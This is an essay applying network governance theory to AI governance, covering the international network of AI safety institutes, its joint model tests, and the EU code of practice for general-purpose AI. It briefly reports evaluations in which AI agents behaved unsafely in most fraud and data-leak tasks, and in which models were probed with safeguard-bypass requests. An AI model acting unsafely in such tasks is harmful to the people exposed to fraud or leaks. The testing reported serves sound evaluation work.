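# Network governance theory and the governance of AI

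## What network governance theory says

Network governance theory belongs to public administration, the academic study of how governments work. It deals with situations in which many public and private organisations have to act together and none can give orders to all the rest. The theory grew largely out of research on local government and on health and welfare services. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because the situation there is similar. Governments have legal authority, a small number of companies have the most advanced models and much of the knowledge about them, and outside researchers have expertise that governments and companies both want.

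Two versions of the theory matter most. The British political scientist R.A.W. Rhodes asked in the 1990s what happens to a state when networks do much of its work. Keith Provan and Patrick Kenis, who study organisations, asked in 2008 how the members of a network should run it to make it effective.

### Governing without government

By the mid-1990s Conservative governments in Britain had privatised state enterprises, moved work out of government departments into agencies and contracted services out to private firms. A service that one department used to run might now need half a dozen organisations. In *The New Governance* (1996), Rhodes asked who was governing under these arrangements. He began with the fashionable word "governance", which people were using in place of "government" without explaining the difference.

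Rhodes found at least six uses of the word "governance". For some people it meant the minimal state or, in a phrase Rhodes takes from Gerry Stoker, "the acceptable face of spending cuts". Company directors and accountants meant corporate governance, the system for directing and controlling an organisation. Others meant new public management, which brings private-sector methods and market incentives into public services. The World Bank wanted "good governance" from the countries it lent to, meaning an efficient civil service, independent courts, audited public funds and a free press. Jan Kooiman, a theorist of government, used the word for what Rhodes calls a socio-cybernetic system, in which policy outcomes emerge from interactions among many actors, none with enough knowledge or power to impose a solution. Rhodes chose the sixth use, stipulating that governance refers to "self-organizing,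 interorganizational networks". He admits that any such narrowing is arbitrary, but argues that his definition helps explain what was changing in Britain.

The article lists four features of these networks. First, the organisations depend on one another. Second, they keep interacting, because each needs resources that others have and because they must keep negotiating their shared purposes. Third, their interactions resemble a game based on trust, with rules the players negotiate. Fourth, the network has considerable autonomy from the state. Rhodes says that networks organise themselves and do not answer to the state, though the state can steer them indirectly and imperfectly. He added that qualification after a colleague, Andrew Dunsire, regretted that an earlier version had left steering out. It is a bigger concession than it looks, because it makes autonomy a matter of degree, and Rhodes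 does not say how much autonomy a network needs to count as one.

Networks coordinate people through trust and mutual adjustment. The two older ways of coordinating people are markets, which use price competition, and hierarchies, which use command. Rhodes thinks none of the three is good or bad in itself, and that the choice should depend on which one works in the given conditions.

Resource dependence holds a network together. Each organisation needs money, knowledge, authority or access that others hold, so it has to bargain for them. *Network Governance and the Differentiated Polity* (Rhodes, 2017) traces the idea to American organisation theory, above all James Thompson's 1967 work. In Thompson's account, one organisation has power over another to the extent that it can supply what the other needs and cannot get elsewhere.

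Rhodes's example is home care for elderly people, which can involve staff from more than six agencies across the public, private and voluntary sectors. Suppose the local council has the budget, the health service has the nurses and a charity has the volunteers who visit every day. The council can threaten to withdraw its money, but if there is only one such charity in town, the threat is weak because the two need each other about equally. Rhodes concludes that diplomatic skill in maintaining relationships matters far more in home care than enforcing contract targets.

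Rhodes sees this as part of a broader change, the hollowing out of the state. British government was losing functions to private owners, to agencies and other new service providers, and to the institutions of the European Union. Its officials were also losing discretion, as new public management drew a sharper line between politics and administration. Ministers compensated by centralising control of finance, while the delivery of services became less centralised. Rhodes doubts that control of money gives central government enough influence. He cites Swedish experience to suggest that agencies with a near-monopoly of expertise, whose many small decisions add up to the policy, will end up directing the departments that are supposed to direct them. He therefore warns that networks "become autonomous and resist central guidance", and adds that hollowing out also weakens accountability.

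Rhodes continued the argument in the book *Understanding Governance* (1997), which has chapters on the new governance and the hollowing out of the state. Critics have since disputed how far the state lost control, and Rhodes returned to that question in *Understanding Governance: Ten Years On* (2007). Another critique, *Rhodes' Contribution to Governance Theory*, argues that Rhodes ties governance too narrowly to networks, applies his definition inconsistently and lacks the tools to deal with interests, power and conflict. The last criticism seems a little unfair to a theory whose central idea, resource dependence, is an account of power. It is fairer as a criticism of the four features, which emphasize trust and agreed rules but don't specify each player's bargaining strength.

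Rhodes also acknowledges a practical gap in a footnote. He knew of almost no discussion of the conditions under which networks are effective, or of what effectiveness would mean.

### Three ways to run a network

Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance* (2008), seek to explain why one network produces results and another does not. Klijn (2008), in *Governance and Governance Networks in Europe*, separates research on policy networks, where he places Rhodes and where the usual question is who gets access to decisions, from research on how separate organisations deliver a service together. Provan and Kenis's work is much closer to the research on services.

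Provan and Kenis deliberately define a network narrowly, as "three or more legally autonomous organizations" that work together for a collective goal as well as their own goals. Joint ventures with shared ownership do not count. A network may be started by its members or required by a government, but it must be set up for a purpose. Provan and Kenis borrow the term "goal-directed" for such networks and contrast them with "serendipitous" networks, which develop as opportunities arise.

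A goal-directed network has no owner or boss, and its members follow its rules voluntarily. Provan and Kenis argue that it still needs governing, because somebody has to settle conflicts, find resources and see that members do what they joined to do. They define an effective network as one that achieves something its members could not normally have achieved separately. They leave open what it should achieve, since different groups will judge a network by different results. Two researchers can therefore apply the theory correctly to the same network and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is effective.

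The forms of governance follow from two questions. Does one organisation govern on behalf of the others? If it does, is it a member?

Under shared governance, the members run the network together, with no single organisation leading it or representing it as a whole. They do this through regular meetings or more informally, and they have roughly equal power over joint decisions.

A lead organisation is a network member that coordinates all the major activities and key decisions, and it holds more power than the other members. In a community health network the leader may be a hospital, and in community policing it is likely to be the police department. The lead organisation may pay the network's running costs itself, collect contributions from members or control their access to outside funding.

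The remaining form is the network administrative organisation, a separate body set up to run the network but not to do the members' work. It can be one person, or an office with a director, staff and a board that includes some or all members. The board typically handles strategy and leaves daily operations to the director.

In *Between Promise and Performance*, Whetsell, Leiblein and Wagner (2019) apply Provan and Kenis's framework to Sematech, a consortium that fourteen American chipmakers and the US Department of Defense created in 1987, after Japanese firms had taken the largest share of the world market. The department contributed about $100 million a year for ten years and stayed fairly hands-off. Members paid roughly one per cent of sales, within limits, and sent staff to a joint research plant in Texas. Whetsell and colleagues classify Sematech as a network administrative organisation.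 They consider a lead organisation too inflexible for fast-moving technology, and shared governance too unstable for an industry in crisis. But Sematech fits the category imperfectly, because it also carried out research, whereas Provan and Kenis define the administrative body as one that exists exclusively to govern.

Which form suits which network? Provan and Kenis propose that it depends on four conditions.

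| Form | Trust | Number of members | Goal consensus | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | High density | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Low density, highly centralised | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organisation | Moderate density; members monitor the administrative body | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

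Density of trust means how widely trust extends across a network's members. Shared governance needs widespread trust, so a few close pairs of members are not enough to sustain it. A network run by a lead organisation needs less, because each member mainly has to get along with the leader. A network run by an administrative body needs a level in between, since the members must trust one another enough to oversee that body jointly.

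Coordination gets harder as a network grows because the number of possible pairs rises faster than the number of members. A network of *n* members contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 15 for six members, 28 for eight and 190 for twenty. (Provan and Kenis call this growth exponential. It is quadratic, but their point still holds.) A central coordinator reduces the number of links needed to about one per member. Without a coordinator, members of a large network either neglect important issues or spend much of their time coordinating, and distance makes this worse. Provan and Kenis estimate that shared governance is most likely to work with fewer than six to eight organisations, though they expect networks to cope with more when trust is widespread among members. The estimate is best read as a rule of thumb, because they base it on research about small groups and not on a count of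 networks that succeeded or failed.

Goal consensus is agreement on what the network is for and how it should pursue that purpose. It is distinct from trust, which comes from reputation and past dealings. Organisations that agree can govern themselves. Where they agree only partly, a lead organisation can, at least for a while, take decisions that the others would not settle among themselves. Where they hardly agree, Provan and Kenis see little point in having a network.

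The need for network-level skills depends partly on how interdependent the members' tasks are and partly on outside pressure. Somebody may have to raise money, monitor quality, lobby, or shield the network from a change in regulation. Individual members often lack these skills. A lead organisation may have some of them, but it acquired them for its own purposes. An administrative body can hire people who have them if it has the budget.

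Each row of the table is a combination of conditions, and many networks will not match any row. For example, a network might have thirty members who barely trust one another and disagree about half of what they are doing. Its size suggests an administrative body, but the level of disagreement suggests a lead organisation. For such cases, the theory offers only the general proposition that the worse the mismatch between a network's form and its conditions, the more likely the network is to be ineffective, dissolve or change its form.

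### Tensions, and why change runs one way

Provan and Kenis describe three tensions that managers face under any form of network governance, even a suitable one, though the balance within each tension differs by form.

Networks face a trade-off between efficiency and inclusion, because decisions take longer when more members take part. Shared governance favours inclusion, and its typical problem is burn-out. Enthusiasm fades, a few members end up doing most of the work, and they gradually gain control. A lead organisation is quicker, but the other members may lose commitment as the network comes to serve the leader's needs. An administrative body balances the two more evenly but leans towards efficiency, and it risks seeming bureaucratic to the people it serves.

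A network needs legitimacy with both its members and outsiders. Members, some of whom may be competitors, have to believe that cooperating is worthwhile. Funders and governments have to see the network as a real entity, not just some organisations that meet occasionally. Shared governance is better at building legitimacy with members, while a lead organisation is better at building it with outsiders, who already know it. Administrative bodies attend to both, but one after the other. In earlier research on networks of small firms, Provan and Sherrie Human had found that attention shifted from one group to the other only after neglect had caused a crisis.

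The last tension is between flexibility and stability. Under shared governance, members come and go and the arrangements adapt. The two forms with a central coordinator are more stable, which helps members build long-term relationships but makes it harder to respond when circumstances change.

Because of this difference in flexibility, a network that has adopted a central coordinator has fewer forms left to move to. Members can move from shared governance to either a lead organisation or an administrative body. From a lead organisation, they are likely to move only to an administrative body. Provan and Kenis expect hardly any movement from an administrative body. Once leadership has staff and settled roles, it is hard to return it to the members. The conditions that made a coordinator attractive are also hard to reverse. A network that has grown to forty members, few of whom trust one another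 closely, will seldom shrink to six close partners. None of these moves is automatic, because members have to decide to hand the running of the network to an outside body, and some prefer to struggle on with a form that no longer suits them.

### What later research found

The claims in the last two sections are eight propositions that Provan and Kenis derived from existing literature and their own observation of networks. They did not test the propositions, acknowledged that no empirical research existed on how the tensions play out, and called their article "a starting point".

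In *Modes of network governance revisited* (2023), van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues looked for these tests. They began with 1,357 English-language journal articles that cited the 2008 paper and appeared in the Social Sciences Citation Index. Screening titles and abstracts left 300, and closer reading left 184. To qualify, an article had to be empirical, study a whole network and deal with network governance as Provan and Kenis define it. The review therefore leaves out research on similar questions that doesn't cite the 2008 paper.

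The typology has held up reasonably well as a vocabulary, since all three forms occur in practice. Among the 148 studies that dealt with a single form, 50 described a network administrative organisation, 35 a lead organisation and 12 shared governance. Most of the others found hybrids or arrangements that fit none of the three labels.

The table has much less evidence behind it. Only six of the 184 studies considered all four conditions. For shared governance, the reviewers found partial support from a single study, on trust. For lead organisations, one study partly confirmed the row, on trust and size, and another partly contradicted it, on trust and goal consensus. The contrary study attributed the divergence to resource dependence in a developing country, which suggests that Rhodes's variable may be missing from Provan and Kenis's list. The row for administrative bodies had the most support.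 Two studies supported it explicitly and one implicitly, while a fourth gave mixed results.

Evidence for the expected direction of change is also mixed. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions moved from informal shared governance to a lead organisation and then to an administrative body, as predicted. But another network went from a lead organisation to a hybrid with shared governance while its members were repairing trust, and a system for adapting to sea-level rise became less centralised over time.

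The weakness is partly due to the kind of research available. About 85 per cent of the studies were case studies, 77 per cent used data from a single point in time, and the largest group concerned health and social care, mostly in rich countries. It is also partly due to the theory, because nobody has settled how to measure the density of trust across a network, or where "moderately low" consensus ends and "moderately high" begins. Van den Oord and colleagues concluded that, as of 2023, all eight propositions were "still to be verified". Whetsell and colleagues had already had the same problem when studying Sematech. They found the network literature useful for describing the consortium but had to turn to economics and strategic management for testable hypotheses.

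The three forms are therefore safe to use as descriptions, and the table is a source of hypotheses. If an AI body has twenty members, no coordinator and little agreement about its purpose, that is a reason to check whether it has problems.

### Loose networks and goal-directed ones

Rhodes applies the word "network" to things of a very different size than Provan and Kenis do. AI governance as a whole may be a network in Rhodes's loose sense, because governments, AI companies, standards bodies and research institutes need things from one another, bargain continually and have no common superior. Even this is open to question, because Rhodes also requires considerable autonomy from the state, and a binding law with penalties reduces that autonomy.

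AI governance as a whole is not a goal-directed network. It has no list of members and no goal that all the participants have adopted, so it makes no sense to ask whether it has too many members or the wrong form of governance. Those questions apply only to bounded bodies made up of at least three identifiable, legally autonomous organisations that pursue a purpose together. Neither Rhodes nor Provan and Kenis wrote about AI in these works, so applying their terms to AI is an interpretation that has to be argued separately for each body.

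Polycentric governance, an idea associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, describes many independent centres of decision-making, each with authority to make rules within its own domain. These domains often overlap, and the centres may compete as well as cooperate. The spread of rule-making authority makes the arrangement polycentric, whereas Rhodes's networks depend on exchanging resources and Provan and Kenis's depend on a collective goal.

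## The international network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a government-backed research body that studies the risks of the most advanced AI systems. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, institutes do technical research, test models in cooperation with the companies that make them, and write guidance for government and industry. CSIS compares them to the American road safety agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. But the agency can buy the cars it tests, while an institute usually needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

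The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first institutes in November 2023. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network. Its members first met in San Francisco that November: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but took part only through the EU, and Kenya joined after the Seoul summit.

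The network still has the same ten members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They plan to write more guidance, particularly on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

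### What the joint tests did

Members ran three joint tests between late 2024 and July 2025, mainly to study how to test AI models. The results provide little evidence about the safety of the newest models.

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a joint testing pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They gave the same tests to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. On a set of school maths problems, the Singaporean institute first measured 89.9 per cent accuracy and the American institute 96.4. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to how their software extracted answers and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

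On a reading-comprehension test, the Americans scored the model at 82.7 and the British at 73.3. Debugging could not remove the gap, because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. Neither score is wrong, but the British score is closer to what the model does when asked plainly, and the American score is closer to what it can do with help. Institutes that want to compare results have to agree on which of these they are measuring.

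The second exercise covered ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on requests involving crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, though the results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Each language had only one full run and few human reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

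In the third exercise, members tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the fraud and leakage strand used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools. The agents behaved safely in about 40 per cent of the English tasks. The best results for any combination of model and risk were 60 to 70 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent in the earlier conversational tests, although the models and tasks differed too much for a close comparison. The institutes also used two other AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. These models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases and were usually more lenient.

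### The four conditions

The network meets Provan and Kenis's definition of a goal-directed network because it has ten identifiable members that share a purpose and take no orders from one another. The founders did not base its design on this theory, and the main proposals for its structure don't use it either, so applying the theory's four conditions to the network is an interpretation.

The network has ten members, slightly more than the six to eight organisations at which Provan and Kenis expect shared governance to start struggling. These members form 45 possible pairs and are spread across distant time zones. But having ten members does not rule out shared governance, and the members have kept the working groups small. Only three institutes ran the pilot, and only three ran the cybersecurity tests.

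**Trust.** The exchange of code and logs in the pilot suggests some trust, but the teams used a public model and public tests, so they had few secrets to protect. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) expect that institutes may withhold details of a model's design, or techniques for drawing out its full abilities, in case a rival country uses them to build stronger systems. They also suggest sharing methods for some national security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. That would produce a few close partnerships inside a looser group, a pattern that Provan and Kenis think cannot sustain shared governance.

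These are predictions about what institutes might withhold, not records of refusals. The Canadian institute has argued for "selective disclosure", publishing test methods but withholding dangerous material such as datasets on chemical and biological weapons. This isn't good evidence of distrust either, because an institute can keep a dataset from the public and still share it with its partners. Such examples don't show how many of the 45 pairs trust each other.

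**Goal consensus.** In their *Mission Statement* (2024), the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out to advance AI safety, help governments understand the risks and propose ways to reduce them. Two leading members then changed direction. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency that houses the centre, gave it the task of advocating for US interests. By then the network had also dropped "safety" from its name.

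*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical account, concludes that the United States withdrew from joint testing and that the network's coordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise. But it hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's 2026 guidance builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. "Nominal" may be a fair description of the network's role in testing, but it seems too strong for its work on methods.

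A simpler explanation is that the members found a narrower goal they could all accept. A government that wants to restrict dangerous models and a government that wants companies to sell more models both need reliable measurements. Agreement on how to measure looks moderately high. It is much less clear whether the members agree on what governments should do with the measurements, and the new name allows them to avoid that question.

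Joint testing needs many network-level skills. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, wrote the guide for human reviewers and built a calculator so that everyone computed results the same way. Testing agents was harder. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes had to decide which parts of a software tool to translate along with the task. Kenya wrote new fraud scenarios, and France and South Korea ran variations of the tests. No single institute could easily have supplied all of this expertise, and someone had to coordinate the contributions.

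The network's size, skills and agreement on a narrow goal point towards a network administrative organisation, though not decisively. That form still fits if trust extends only moderately across the members, but a lead organisation fits better if trust runs mainly through one or two powerful institutes. The evidence on trust is too thin to choose between the two forms.

The network falls between shared governance and a lead organisation, and is best described as shared governance with one member acting as coordinator. It began with a loose version of shared governance. Adan and colleagues thought it was better understood as a gathering of entities than as an entity, because it had no formal procedure for admitting members or taking decisions. Institutes with the relevant skills led each test. Britain's appointment as coordinator is a step towards a lead organisation, the direction Provan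 and Kenis would expect. But Britain's role in the announcement is only "helping shape efforts", which falls well short of controlling the main decisions.

Despite the mismatch, the network has met Provan and Kenis's minimum standard for effectiveness, since its members could not normally have carried out ten-language testing alone. However, the British institute's account of the network's work in July 2026 mentions guidance and articles but no fourth joint test. That might be a sign of strain, or the members might have decided that they had learned enough to write the guidance, and the theory does not provide a way to tell which.

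### Who would run a secretariat?

Two proposals from late 2024 would have given the network a more formal centre. *Safer together*, an article based on a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, compares three kinds of secretariat. Adan and colleagues prefer a mixture, with permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, and one to three rotating seats for others. The second column below describes these proposals in Provan and Kenis's terms.

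| Proposed secretariat | Closest form of governance | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotates among members | Shared governance, or a temporary lead organisation if the host sets the agenda | Every member gets a turn at influence | Priorities drift and knowledge gets lost |
| Fixed in one country | Lead organisation if the host's institute runs it; administrative organisation if separate staff answer to all members | Continuity | The host's priorities dominate |
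| Hosted by an international organisation | Administrative organisation, though the host has other work | Credibility and steadier funding | Slow procedures and less attention to the most advanced AI |
| Two permanent members plus rotating ones | Two lead organisations sharing the role | Continuity with some rotation | Dependence on the two permanent members |

The mixed proposal shows the danger of relying on a few strong members. Within a year of its publication, both likely permanent members had renamed their institutes, and the American one had missed two joint tests. An independent secretariat would have been less exposed to such changes, but it would have needed funding. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which discusses secretariats for the AI summits, warns that the choice of host can damage trust. For example, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, might host such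 a body, but China is not a member. Neither are Kenya and Singapore, which are already in the network.

Adan and colleagues would also divide the membership into tiers. Core members, which have established institutes or equivalent bodies, would vote and lead working groups. Associate members, with newer programmes, would join the working groups without voting. Observers could include companies, universities and civil society organisations, which would advise on specific projects. Particular Chinese organisations might join as associates or observers if the core members would not accept the Chinese government.

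In the theory's terms, tiers ease the trade-off between efficiency and inclusion, because more organisations can contribute without increasing the number that must agree. The core may still be too large for shared governance, however. When the network first met, seven of the ten members had an institute, had announced one or had an office doing the same work. Limiting the core to those seven would have made Australia, France and Kenya second-tier members of a network they had helped to launch.

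### What the companies control

The network's members are all public bodies, but much of what they want to study belongs to companies. The first two joint tests avoided this problem by using models that developers had released for download. The third also included closed models, but an institute needs more access than an ordinary customer has if it wants to test a model before release or examine its internal workings.

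In 2024 the director of the US institute, Elizabeth Kelly, told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on testing. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that dislikes how an institute handles its information can become less cooperative. Adan and colleagues point out that companies may be less willing to permit tests if they know an institute will pass the results to nine others. An institute may therefore withhold results even from partners it trusts completely, to avoid losing access to the next model.

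This is resource dependence in Rhodes's sense, and it is mutual. Companies want the credibility of a government test and governments' security expertise. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that urged Congress to give the US institute a firm legal basis. But the companies have the stronger position before a model's release, because only they can supply it. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception among the members, since it has legal powers over developers.

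Companies can also turn to other testers. By September 2026, several leading developers had called for outside organisations to place evaluators inside their companies. More than 100 people responded by signing the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its terms, companies would choose evaluators they do not own, let those evaluators control what they publish, and never tie payment to the findings. Wider access would be an improvement, but a government institute loses some bargaining power if companies can pick their evaluators. The network may still have influence here, because it wrote its 2026 guidance for such outside evaluators.

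Provan and Kenis's four conditions mostly concern relations among members. They barely cover an outsider that controls what every member needs, except as one of the pressures that increase the demand for skills. Rhodes's theory explains this part of the case better.

### Networks or a central body?

The dispute over a secretariat is about how to run a network, and it is separate from the larger dispute over whether networks are enough or AI needs a central international authority. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a central office, but a secretariat could organise joint tests for the ten institutes without gaining any power to make rules for them.

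The UN secretary-general António Guterres and the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman have both proposed an international AI authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes developing the institute network as one stage in a larger plan and compares the network's evaluations to the agency's nuclear safeguards. The comparison is weak at present because nuclear inspectors work under agreements that oblige states to admit them, while the network has no such right of entry to AI companies.

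Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, think it is too early for a central body. AI changes quickly, and they doubt that any one government or organisation could keep up. They argue that small groups of like-minded countries can move faster than the whole world, and cite the G7, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. If there are many bodies, the others can continue when one fails, and duplicated work can serve as a set of natural experiments.

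Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute data when a connection breaks. They do not use Rhodes or Provan and Kenis. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, reach a similar conclusion from Ostrom's work on polycentric governance. They admit that there are many initiatives and few people to staff them.

The internet analogy works for part of this case. When the United States did not take part in the second and third tests, the other institutes still ran larger tests than the pilot. But rerouting works on the internet because one cable can carry the same data as another. Kenya's institute cannot replace the American one in dealing with American companies, and adding more institutes does not make up for a lack of access to an unreleased model.

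*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws on the history of trade, environmental and other international agreements. A central body can have more political power and can save members the cost of attending many separate forums, which matters most to poorer countries and civil society. It can also prevent contradictions between agreements. For instance, the treaty protecting the ozone layer created a problem for climate policy by encouraging the use of substitute chemicals that are powerful greenhouse gases.

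But central bodies are slow to create and hard to reform. Tariff negotiations took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, and 91 months among 125 parties in the round that began in 1986. A central body may also have to weaken its rules to attract the most powerful states. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed body could help, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, and whether they coordinate and fill gaps without a central authority.

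Kerry and colleagues think that distributed governance is the best fit for AI, while Cihon and colleagues treat its success as something to check, so the two papers are less opposed than their titles suggest. The institute network does fairly well on the first two of Cihon and colleagues' criteria. Its members found that their methods conflicted, worked out why and wrote common guidance. It does poorly on the third because members have not secured a common right to test unreleased models and have no joint power to act if a test reveals a serious danger.

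A central body would not necessarily do better. Many of the leading companies are based in the United States, and a body without American support would have trouble getting access to their models. A body designed to win that support might end up with a mandate as narrow as the network's current one. Cihon and colleagues had warned that the problem may be geopolitical rather than structural. The network's record supports Kerry and colleagues on the development of testing methods, but it gives little reason to think that a network of public bodies without legal powers can oversee companies.

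## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike most members of the institute network, the European Union can legally require companies to act. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into their products. The Act describes these duties in broad terms, so the EU brought together independent experts, companies, academics and civil society groups to fill in the details. The independent experts then wrote a code of practice that companies can choose to sign.

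The code could be the work of a network doing what a government department would once have done, as Rhodes's theory suggests, or of a government using a network as one of its tools. Both descriptions are interpretations, because the EU's documents do not describe the code in terms of network governance theory. The EU is not a state, but that matters less here than the power of its executive, the European Commission, to enforce the AI Act directly against companies.

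### Writing the code

Article 56 of the Act tasks the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, with encouraging and facilitating codes of practice. The office may invite model providers and national authorities to help draw them up, and civil society, industry and academics may support the process. The article also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

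The AI Office opened the process in September 2024 and chose independent experts to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with identifying the most serious risks, technical measures against them, and how companies should manage risk internally. The process involved 13 experts and more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, smaller businesses, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society organisations, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

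The experts produced three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and participants commented on each. The final text was due in May but came late, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the fallback date. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate.

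The thousand participants were too many to negotiate with one another as equals. Most of them commented on drafts, and a small group of experts decided what to keep. The AI Office chose those experts and set the timetable, and the Commission had the final say on whether to approve the code. The process therefore only partly fits Rhodes's definition, because the participants depended on one another and interacted repeatedly but did not organise themselves.

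The code has three chapters. Two, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

One commitment in the safety chapter shows which decisions are made in the law, which in the code and which by the companies. The Act requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code requires each provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. Each company then decides who holds them. The measure was still unclear enough that, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis and a checklist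 for it.

### What signing changes

A company's legal duties come from the AI Act and are the same whether or not it signs the code. Signing changes how the company can show that it is meeting them.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports that about 26 companies signed at the start and that Meta had already announced it would not. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list.

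| Choice | Example | How the company shows that it complies with the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signs all three chapters | OpenAI | By following the code |
| Signs the safety chapter only | xAI | By following the code on safety, and by other adequate means on transparency and copyright |
| Does not sign | Meta | By other adequate means throughout |

The European Commission offers companies that sign the code less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also promised, in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, so they know roughly what the regulator will check. A company that does not sign has more freedom to design its own methods, but it has to persuade the regulator that they are good enough.

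Signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce to apply the code consistently. It looks like a goal-directed network, because its members are separate companies with a common purpose and it has rules of procedure and a membership list. Its chair, the AI Office, may resemble a lead organisation, but it is an institution that can fine them, whereas Provan and Kenis had in mind a leader whose authority the other members accept voluntarily.

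### What each side needed

The EU had legal authority and controlled access to its market, while the companies had the models and most of the detailed knowledge of how they worked. A regulator can require a company to test for dangerous abilities without knowing much about its systems, but it needs technical knowledge to specify a useful test and access to the systems to check the result.

This is resource dependence, and the EU's dependence is visible in its staffing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. Outside experts can partly make up for the small staff. The EU has a scientific panel, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But outside experts cannot supply a company's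 internal records, so the EU still depends on companies for those.

The companies needed the Commission to accept that a particular way of working complies with the Act. They could comply without signing the code, but no one else could give them the same certainty.

Some civil society groups thought this exchange gave the companies too much influence. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model providers had attended dedicated workshops with the experts leading the drafting, while other participants had much less direct contact. When the Commission announced the process, it had justified the workshops by saying that the providers would be the main users of the code, and it had promised to make minutes available to the other participants.

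Both points are reasonable. People who write technical rules have to ask those who will carry them out whether the rules make sense, and minutes let others see what was said. But minutes do not give a copyright holder or a human rights group the same chance to answer an objection before the next draft. Unequal access also does not prove that companies got the text they wanted. Meta complained that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI rejected two of its three chapters. To show capture, a critic would have to trace particular changes between drafts to company requests and show that those changes weakened the protection.

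Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, offer a broader explanation for the companies' influence. They start from John Kingdon's account of policy change rather than network governance theory. In Kingdon's account, a new policy becomes likely when a recognised problem, an available solution and political support come together. They add technology to these three elements and argue that large technology companies can now influence all four at once. The companies own the infrastructure, and the arrival of ChatGPT drew attention to a technology that they largely controlled.

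Their argument fits the code fairly well. The same company may build a model, explain its risks to regulators, propose a way of measuring them and run the measurement. However, the companies had a great deal of influence over what the rules said and much less power to decide whether there would be any.

### Did the state retreat?

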